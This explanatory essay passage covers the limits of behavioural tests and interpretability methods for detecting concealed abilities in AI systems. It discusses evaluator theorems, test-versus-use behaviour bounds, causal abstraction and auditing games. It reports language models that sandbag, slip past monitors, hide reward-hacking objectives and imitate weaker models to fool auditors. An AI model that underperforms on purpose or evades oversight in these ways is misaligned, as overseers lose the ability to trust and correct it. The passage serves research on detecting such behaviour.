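The third system cannot pass, because it must give the same reply to both circles, and that reply cannot be both red and blue. So when a system passes on all four cards, the evaluator has certified that it distinguishes red from blue. But the first two systems give identical replies, so the evaluator cannot tell whether a system that passes can also see shape. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would certify more about the distinctions a system draws.

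An evaluator who sees both colour and shape helps only if the first system cooperates. If that system returns the exact card each time, the evaluator can conclude that it sees shape. If it carries on as in the table, it fails on both squares, as the second system does, and the evaluator cannot tell which system is present. An evaluator can therefore certify that a system draws a distinction, but not that it lacks one, unless the system cooperates. Experiments to count the turnstile's states were one-sided in the same way.

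If we treat failure as a sign that a system is hiding something, then with the colour-only evaluator we would accuse the third system, which is doing its best, and clear the first, which sees more than it shows. Asking the systems doesn't solve the problem. The test can disprove a claim by the third system that it sees colour, but no behavioural test can disprove a claim by the first that it doesn't see shape.

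Many tasks also require a system to do more than draw a distinction. A photocopier would pass every echo test, but it can't do anything with the difference between a circle and a square. Mahran's results therefore put only a lower limit on what a system can distinguish, and don't measure how well it can use those distinctions.

The theorem assumes that the same input always gets the same reply, which rules out memory between tests. If the evaluator always sends the two red cards first and then the two blue ones, a system that only counts cards can pass without detecting colour, so even the positive certificate fails. Sending the cards in an unpredictable order would make it much harder to pass by counting. Conversational AI systems carry information from one message to the next, so an evaluator has to clear that information before each test for the theorem to apply.

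Random replies weaken the certificate less. If the third system tosses a coin to choose red or blue, it has at most a one in four chance of passing on both circles. Its chance of passing ten rounds with both circles is at most 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

The negative half of the result requires the first system to work out how a system that sees only colour would reply, and to give exactly that reply every time. The theorem shows that such replies exist, but not that a real system could work them out. Mahran discusses experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), who instructed language models to underperform on tests while another model monitored their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models did not know about it and 16–36% when they did. Knowing about the monitor helped the models avoid detection, but the monitor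 still caught most attempts.

Even an imperfect imitation doesn't prove concealment. If the first system slips and returns a red square for a red square, an evaluator who sees shape learns that it is not the second system, but it might still be an honest system with unusual perception. The evaluator can treat the slip as evidence of concealment only by assuming something about how honest systems behave.

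### More realistic tests and monitoring in use

The obvious reply is to make tests harder to recognise, or to measure the system in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. A result in Santos-Grueiro's paper supports this. Let R be the situation, either test or use, with each equally likely, and let Z be everything the system can observe. The probability of any action can then differ between test and use by at most

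√(2 · I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) is the information that Z carries about the situation, in natural units. If Z carries none, the system must behave the same way in both. Suppose the only clue is a yes-or-no sign that points the right way 60% of the time. The information is then about 0.02 and the limit is 0.20, so a system that refuses a dangerous request in 95% of tests must refuse it at least 75% of the time in use. If the sign is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 0.86, which guarantees very little.

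This makes realistic tests worth the effort, but it's hard to make everything in Z realistic. If testers ask different questions from users, the questions can reveal that it's a test. Replaying real conversations removes that difference. Real consequences are harder to imitate, since a system that can check whether a payment went through may find out that the bank is fake.

A small average difference can also matter. Suppose a clue never occurs in tests but occurs in one of every 10,000 real conversations. It carries almost no information on average, and the rate of bad behaviour can differ between tests and real use by at most 0.01 percentage points. But if the system has a million conversations a day, it could still behave badly in 100 of them.

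Varying the test has proved practical for cars. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method that uses vehicle tests to find suspicious changes in a car's emission controls without reading its code. The tests vary conditions that a defeat device might rely on. If a car pollutes much more after a harmless change, that is good evidence that something inside it responds to the change. The tests don't identify what is responding, and they work only for conditions that somebody thought of varying.

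Monitoring a system in real use removes the need to guess which conditions to test. If a monitor examines 10,000 randomly chosen uses and finds no fault, we can be about 95% confident that the fault rate was below 0.03%, however the system works inside. No amount of laboratory testing can establish this about real use. The result holds only if the system can't tell which uses will be examined and the monitor detects any fault in the uses it examines. It also applies only to the period and users sampled.

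Recognising faults was easy in the Volkswagen case, because an instrument in the exhaust measured the pollution directly. A monitor that reads an AI system's answers may resemble the evaluator who saw only colour. Mahran shows that adding a second monitor helps only if it can distinguish some inputs that the first confuses. In the same way, a second evaluator would have to see something other than colour, such as shape, because looking at colour more carefully would not help. Asking a model to explain its answers adds little for a similar reason, since the model writes the explanation too. A log that the model cannot alter is better.

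Monitoring also finds problems only after they occur. Volkswagen's device was in a dozen models over at least six years, and the cars were already on the road when the university tested them.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence from inside the system. But Mahran's asymmetry applies to internal measurements too. If a probe gives the same reading for two internal states, the matching readings don't show that the system treats those states alike. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for studying neural networks' internals and think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to find the failures that behavioural tests miss.

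Changing a system's internals can reveal more than recording them. Mahran discusses work by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to the weights of language models. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but when the researchers had instructed the models to underperform, it raised their scores, and the increase was significant in all 17 combinations of model and test. One likely explanation is that the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' underlying ability. This doesn't contradict Mahran's theorem, which is about the behaviour of an unchanged system.

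## Does intervening on the internal parts settle how a system works?

When Tice and colleagues added noise to language models that had been instructed to underperform, the models' scores rose, but this didn't show how they had been producing their wrong answers. To find that out, an examiner has to change particular parts with some idea of what each one does. This is easy for circuits A and B, which have only two inner wires each. A neural network may have billions of weights, and someone who can read and change all of them may still not know which algorithm the network follows.

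### Reading a variable and showing that the system uses it

Suppose someone adds a wire to circuit B, and this wire carries the value of a AND b but leads nowhere. A meter on the wire reads 1 exactly when both inputs are on, so an examiner who only takes readings might think the circuit works like circuit A. Cutting the wire doesn't change the circuit's output, because the rest of the circuit doesn't use the wire's signal.

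*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar addition to a language model, an extra unit that is −1 when a sentence is about a man and +1 when it is about a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the model's output would stay the same. A *probe*, a small program trained to read a variable from a network's activations, could still recover the gender perfectly from this unit. A successful probe therefore shows that the activations carry some information, but not that any later step depends on it.

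Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information for its task, and the state must be able to be wrong. Wire v in circuit A meets all three. It is on exactly when both inputs are on, the output depends on it, and forcing it on when the input is 10 makes the circuit answer as though both inputs were on.

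In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello contains information about the board and whether it uses that information. They trained the network on the moves so far in each game, and their probes could read the state of the board from its activations. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe read a different board. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, whereas they could have stayed the same if the network did not use the information the probe read.

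However, an effect on the output does not by itself settle how the system works. Unplugging circuit A stops it from ever giving 1, but the plug doesn't represent anything about the inputs. The absence of an effect can also mislead, because a network may compensate for a removed part. The examiner needs a precise prediction of what should happen when one variable changes and the rest stay the same.

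### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A *causal abstraction* supplies such predictions. Let L be the detailed system and H a simple causal model. One map, τ, translates states of L into states of H, and another, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is a causal abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the detailed system and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

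*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't determine which variables in L correspond to each variable of H. A *constructive* abstraction does, by giving each variable of H its own group of variables in L and a rule for reading its value from them. The groups can't overlap, but some variables in L may belong to no group.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists use. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match within each pair, or if they differ within each pair. A natural algorithm judges the first pair, judges the second, and compares the two judgements. In a small ReLU network that does the task, two of the units compute

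max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ stand for the first pair. Both units are 0 if the pair match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. The algorithm's variable "the first pair match" therefore corresponds to both units together, and the rule for reading it is to check whether they are equal.

The usual way to test an abstraction is an *interchange intervention*. The examiner runs the system on one input, the *base*, while giving an internal part the value it had on another input, the *source*. Suppose the first pair match in the base and the second pair don't, so the answer is "no". The examiner then gives the two units their values from a source in which the first pair differ. Both pairs now count as different, so the algorithm would output "yes", and the examiner checks whether the network does too.

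*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the system and the algorithm give the same output. With N possible inputs there are N² combinations of base and source:

accuracy = (number of combinations with matching outputs) / N²

When N is too large to try every combination, researchers use a random sample.

### Swapping values in the exclusive-or circuits

Suppose the box contains circuit A and the reference model is circuit B, with v playing the part of q. The examiner runs the base 10 and takes the value of this wire from various sources:

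| Source | v | Output of A | q | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With source 11, v becomes 1 and circuit A gives 0. In circuit B, q stays at 0 and p stays at 1, so the output is still 1. With the other three sources, the circuits give the same output. The outputs differ in six of the 16 combinations of base and source, so the accuracy is 10/16, or 0.625. Pairing the wires in any other way gives the same accuracy.

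Perhaps p and q are present in circuit A in some disguised form, spread over u and v. The readings are enough to exclude this:

| Input | (u, v) in A | (p, q) in B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Circuit A's inner wires, u and v, have the same values for inputs 01 and 10, while circuit B's, p and q, have different values, so no rule could compute p and q from u and v. Nor could any rule compute u and v from p and q, because circuit B's inner wires have the same values for 00 and 11 and circuit A's do not. A reading can prove that some information is missing from a given place, though not that a system uses particular information.

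### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standards researchers use to judge explanations of neural networks single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could try every candidate explanation. The first had two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, and they trained it to compute exclusive-or.

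In one search, which began with the parts of the network, the researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each of these sub-networks as logic gates, so that each unit's reading always followed from the readings of the units feeding it. They found 45,543 ways in total, an average of about 536 per sub-network.

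In the other search, the researchers started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that could stand for the algorithms' variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They found 159 ways to do this, including some for each algorithm.

One reason for these large numbers is that the same unit can be interpreted as several different gates. Suppose a unit computes a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count values above 0.5 as on, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5 as on. This happened in a second exclusive-or network, where a single unit could be NAND or NOR depending on the threshold the researchers chose.

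They repeated both searches on many networks trained to compute various logic gates:

| | Median explanations, starting from sub-networks | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Two units per layer | 38 | 8 |
| Five units per layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to place an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading as logic gates. The numbers in the first column would be higher if the researchers had not restricted the search to sub-networks that omit at least 30% of the parts. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if it had fewer spare units.

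A larger network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 sub-networks that each performed the same function as those layers. If any sub-network of the whole network performs the whole network's function, at least 3,209 do.

The first column is weaker evidence about the limits of intervention than the second. Its logic-gate interpretations only had to fit the activations on ordinary runs, and nobody tested them by changing a unit's value. The explanations in the second column passed that kind of test.

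Some of the surviving explanations also differ very little from each other. For the second exclusive-or network, the researchers tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four passed. One is "not both, and at least one", which is circuit A. Another is "not (both or neither)", which uses the same units with on and off exchanged. The other two are longer formulas built from the same two facts, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is. None of the four has the form of circuit B, so the interventions narrowed down the answer.

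Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in these networks, so they knew the mechanism at the level of units and connections, and only the higher-level description was undetermined. They mention that Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be equally happy with several explanations, but someone asking whether the network ever detects that both inputs are on needs the explanations to agree about that. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

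### What happens if any map is allowed

These searches assigned whole units to each variable, but trained networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose two units hold the values h₁ and h₂, and later layers depend only on their sum. Swapping one unit would transfer only part of the variable. The examiner can instead rewrite the state as s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, swap s, and convert back. This is the change of coordinates that made the water tanks and the electronic circuit equivalent.

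*Distributed alignment search* looks for suitable coordinates automatically by adjusting a rotation of the network's activations until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers had failed to find the algorithm for comparing pairs in any group of a trained network's units, but found it with this method.

Since the method fits the map to the desired outputs, a map with enough freedom might succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this is so if the map only has to be reversible within each layer. Any algorithm for a task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

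1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as texts and digital images do.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

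We can illustrate the proof with a network that computes exclusive-or and keeps all four inputs distinct in its hidden layer. To show that the network follows circuit A, we use the map to rewrite each hidden state as three numbers, one for u, one for v and one spare. We choose numbers that each identify the input, so we can work out u from the first and v from the second.

Now we run the network on input 10, but take the number for v from the run on 11. The resulting list never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map can convert it into any hidden state not already in use. Under circuit A, the output should be 0, so we choose a state that makes the network output 0. If we wanted to show that the network follows circuit B, we would choose a state that makes it output 1, so the same network can pass as either circuit. As with Block's machine, the map produces the right output because someone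 stored it in advance.

The theorem doesn't apply to circuits A and B, because their inner wires fail the second condition. Neural networks are more likely to meet it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet it, if we ignore rounding.

A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so the researchers also trained maps of increasing complexity. One test used a small network that compared pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, the accuracy of the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggested that this layer no longer held the algorithm's variables in an accessible form. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

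They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. Only the larger models learned this task, but flexible maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. A random network has learned nothing about names, so the alignment must have come from the map.

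Flexible maps did not always work in practice. One algorithm for comparing pairs stores a copy of the first object in a variable, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small to extract the object, although the network's activations seemed to contain it.

### Rocks and automata

Philosophers had met a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Suppose an automaton alternates between states P and Q, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical conditions as it warms in the sun. If P stands for "the first or third condition" and Q for "the second or fourth", the rock goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the automaton does.

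David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementation also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did and omits the inputs and states in the automaton's table that did not occur. Chalmers also described automata whose states have several components. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. No part of a rock could serve as wire v in circuit A, because changing it would not affect the other parts in the right way.

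Geiger and colleagues restate this idea in terms of causal abstraction. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it after some permitted translation of the system's variables. They point out that the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues brings back Putnam's problem in a stronger form, because the aligned network does respond correctly to interventions. If every translation is permitted, a network that meets the five conditions implements every algorithm for its task.

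One of their examples shows how strange a translation can be. A circuit for comparing two pairs of objects computes D₁, whether the first pair match, and D₂, whether both pairs show the same relation. It computes D₂ directly from the four objects and outputs it, so D₁ has no effect. The circuit has no wire for whether the second pair match, but this follows from D₁ and D₂, so a translation can define a variable for it. Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that judges each pair and compares the judgements. But to change the judgement of the first pair, the examiner has to fix D₁ and also rewrite the equation for D₂.

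Geiger and colleagues accept that this is implementation in a minimal sense, because it gives an examiner complete control over the system in principle. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little. This use of the word is consistent, but with this usage, showing that the network implements circuit A does not settle how the network works, because it may also implement circuit B.

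### Inputs that always coincide

An abstraction can also be misleading when the map is simple. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on an online forum, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. For example, suppose a box has two buttons, a and b, joined by a bar so that nobody can press one without the other. The box and the reference model have these equations:

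Box: m = a, y = m
Reference model: m = b, y = m

The only possible inputs are 00 and 11, so there are four combinations of base and source. In all four, swapping m makes both the box and the reference model give the source's output, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 1. Yet the reference model is wrong about which button matters. If someone removed the bar and pressed only a, the box would give 1, but the reference model would predict 0.

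One reader of the post suggested adding the condition that the inputs are equal to the explanation. The author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism. That seems right, since b has no effect on the current even while the bar is in place. Another reader observed that any abstraction can fail on inputs outside the tested set, because someone can always build a system that behaves differently there, as Moore's turnstile does. The author agreed, but thought the explanation was already wrong for the inputs in the set.

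Interventions can settle this case if they include changes to the inputs, as when Déletang and colleagues chose the pill's position in their maze without regard to the floor. With a language model, that means writing text that contains only one of two features that usually occur together. But researchers may not have noticed that the features coincide.

### Restricting the maps

The most common remedy for overly flexible maps is to allow only linear ones, such as rotations. Networks may store variables in a form that linear maps can find, since each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's own performance as training progressed. The most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model could do the task. The linear map looks like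 the better test here, but the researchers say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

A restriction to linear maps could miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that did this by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They know of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large language model.

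Linear maps can also make a false explanation pass, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues show with the language model that has an extra unit for gender. Let g be the value of that unit, and let n be a quantity that makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. For a sentence about one man, g = −1 and n = −1. For a sentence about one woman, g = 1 and n = −1. An examiner could describe the state by the two numbers

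g and w = n − g

which is a linear and reversible change. For the man's sentence, w = 0. If the examiner swaps in g = 1 from the woman's sentence and keeps w at 0, then n = w + g = 1, and the model writes "are". It looks as though the model makes verbs plural for women. In fact nothing in the model connects gender with number, and the connection comes entirely from the choice of coordinates.

The researchers call such a result a *parasite feature*. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. They found one in a real language model by training a map to fit the invented rule about men and women. The swaps shifted the model's choice of verb as the rule predicted.

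Their other main example is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed the explanation. The explanation was that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, uses a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more general linear map produced the predicted answers.

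Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had linked to the carry. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points over ten trials. The loss was a little larger than for random dimensions, but far smaller than expected if addition depended on this variable. The result is strong evidence against the proposed variable but not proof, because networks can compensate for missing parts. The model could also have a carry elsewhere.

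### Generalisation and rival explanations

Researchers can also test a map on inputs unlike those used to fit it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names absent from the data used to fit it, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general variable in the model.

Geiger and colleagues think that a good explanation should predict how a system will handle new cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that she judges whether each pair matches and then compares the judgements. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should succeed with pairs of arrows too. In a network, the examiner can also check that the same internal variable records whether the arrows match. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) includes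 a similar requirement in its definition, that the two models agree across a set of environments.

How much this helps depends on what is new about the inputs. The parasite features did well on held-out test examples because these were of the same kind as the examples used for fitting. Similarly, pressing the joined buttons more times would not show which one matters.

It also helps to test rival explanations in the same way. An accuracy of 90% means little if the same kind of map reaches 90% on a network with random weights, or for an algorithm known to be false. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did something like this for addition, and found that a map could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten. No sensible method of adding would do that, so success in changing the answer by ten was weak evidence for a carry.

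Like tests of outputs, swaps can distinguish between rival explanations only when those explanations predict different results. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even the alignment between two given models need not be unique. But explanations that survive every swap may still agree on the point in question. In the second exclusive-or network, all four surviving formulas include a gate for whether both inputs are on. Among the formulas considered, the interventions therefore answered a question about that network that no test of its outputs could have answered.

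## How have these methods done on systems whose workings are known?

The exclusive-or networks were small enough for researchers to compare every explanation with the weights. Larger systems with known workings allow a more realistic test. Researchers apply their usual methods as though they did not know how the system works, then check their findings against what is known.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

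Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this test on the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. A simulation based on this wiring can run old video games and lets an experimenter record or change any transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours and studied the simulated chip with standard neuroscience methods.

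Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether any of the methods would lead towards this description.

They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors do small parts of general jobs, such as adding two digits, which that game happened to need and the others did not, but a careless investigator might report one as a "Donkey Kong transistor". The game does depend on the transistor, but knowing this gives little idea of what the transistor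 does.

The wiring diagram and the recordings produced findings that were partly right:

| Method | Finding | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different ways |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
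| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it doesn't affect them | Each affects the other |
| Summarising all the activity in six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

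None of the methods produced the engineers' description of the chip. Missing data can't be the reason, because Jonas and Kording could record everything. They could even simulate the chip perfectly, so a working copy of a system does not by itself explain how it works.

The choice of behaviour was partly responsible, because starting a game involves many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

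Critics object that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge many of the differences. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and a brain can partly reorganise itself after damage. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to study. Their reply is persuasive about noise and the number of parts, but less so about organisation. If the cells in a brain area do similar work, a method that relies on that similarity could succeed on a brain and fail on a chip. The study therefore shows that a method can produce tidy patterns without providing understanding, but not that the same methods fail on brains.

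### Many circuits with one rhythm

A much smaller circuit drives the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of activity in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes the usual simulation, in which seven synapses connect three model cells. The cells fire in a fixed order, and each synapse lets one cell inhibit another.

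In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different cell properties and synapse strengths. About 450,000, or roughly 2%, produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. Circuits with almost indistinguishable rhythms could have very different synapses and cell properties. The researchers had in effect counted part of a very large equivalence class.

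Requiring a closer match in behaviour does not necessarily narrow the possible parameters much. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simpler simulated circuits that had to fire in the same order and with similar timing. Seven of their 15 parameters still varied across more than 94% of the allowed range.

The 450,000 circuits all have the same three cells and the same possible connections. Someone who only wants to know this layout could call them one mechanism, but predicting the effect of a drug that weakens one synapse requires telling them apart. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that disturbing such circuits can reveal differences that don't show in their normal activity. For example, injecting current into a cell shifts the timing of the rhythm, and the size of the shift can reveal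 how strongly the cells are connected.

### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. They often fit an artificial network to the recordings and study that network instead of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested this approach on simulated circuits they had built (*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, 2024).

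Two of the circuits kept a running total of an input signal. One was a *line attractor*, in which a pattern of activity sustains itself and so stays wherever the input has pushed it. The other was a *feedforward chain*, in which each stage passes its signal to later stages without sustaining itself, so the circuit retains the signal until it reaches the end of the chain. The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, but both were line attractors, including the one fitted to the feedforward chain.

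Earlier studies had identified line attractors with the score

log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest times that activity in the fitted model takes to die away. They took a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means that τ₁ was more than 64 times τ₂.

For example, suppose a chain has 1,000 units, each of which holds a signal for about one millisecond before passing it on, and we record only the last five. The whole chain can hold a signal for about a second, so the recorded units change slowly. A model with five units can't pass a signal along for that long, so it can produce slow changes only if some of its activity sustains itself. A unit that feeds a fraction λ of its activity back to itself holds a signal 1/(1 − λ) times as long as it otherwise would, so λ = 0.98 makes the signal last 50 times as long.

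Qian and colleagues prove that when random noise drives every unit and the recording is long enough, the fitted model gets the links between the recorded units right. But it replaces all the unrecorded units with a loop from the first recorded unit back to itself. The strength of this loop approaches 1 as the chain gets longer.

Briefly stimulating that unit would reveal the error. In the real chain, the extra activity would pass through the remaining units and disappear within several milliseconds, while in the model it would persist. Qian and colleagues consider such experiments the obvious way to confirm a line attractor, though they don't know how precisely experimenters would have to target the stimulation in a brain.

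When the real circuit was a line attractor, the method identified it correctly from 5% of the neurons. But the method gives the same answer for a chain, so an investigator can't tell from the answer alone which circuit is present. Preferring simple models makes this worse, because the usual rule for choosing the number of internal variables would have allowed at most two. The problem remained when the researchers tried other fitting methods or added units to the model to stand for the unrecorded neurons.

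Knowing some of the connections in advance can prevent this kind of mistake. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish in which one group of cells drives another. A model without constraints largely missed this connection and had the second group drive itself, much as the fitted chain did. Another model, given a list of which connections between the groups existed but not their strengths, recovered which ones excited, which inhibited, and roughly how strong each was. It also closely predicted how the system would settle after a large disturbance, while the unconstrained model predicted oscillations that did not occur.

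Agreement between fitted models does not show that they are right either. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), researchers trained models on only the current and voltage from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how a nerve cell's voltage depends on hidden variables that control the flow of charged particles. Adding further currents made the fitted models vary less but did not establish that they had recovered the true dynamics. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also warns that accurate reconstruction of neural activity can be an unreliable sign that a model's dynamics are right.

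### Auditing language models with planted flaws

Researchers can also create a test case with a known answer by training a language model to have a particular flaw. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Auditors who don't know what the flaw is then try to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. The model learned to conceal this objective, and four teams then tried to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

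This suggests that inside access helped, but four teams are too few to show it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access still had a one in four chance of being that team. The successful teams may also have owed their success more to having the training data than to having the weights. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can't play again once they know the answer, which makes the game difficult to repeat.

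In another game, investigators misclassified most of the models even with access to their internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to say which models were performing below their ability. It spent up to 160 hours in total reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three normal models. After up to 80 more hours, in which it could also train the models, it had two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

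The underperforming models had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. Mahran proved that an outside evaluator could not detect a perfect imitation, and here even an imperfect one defeated the auditors. The first team had also taught the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, which set off the probes. Training on one correct answer restored the full ability of both underperformers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues note that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

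### Benchmarks that compare access

Automating the auditor makes it possible to run many more games. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, acting as the auditor, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

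| Tools available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings that the model's answer has to start with | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations intended to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools used only inputs and outputs. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only praise while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed it, and no internal tool helped. But when the auditor had the model write messages as the user, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which suggested what to test next. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

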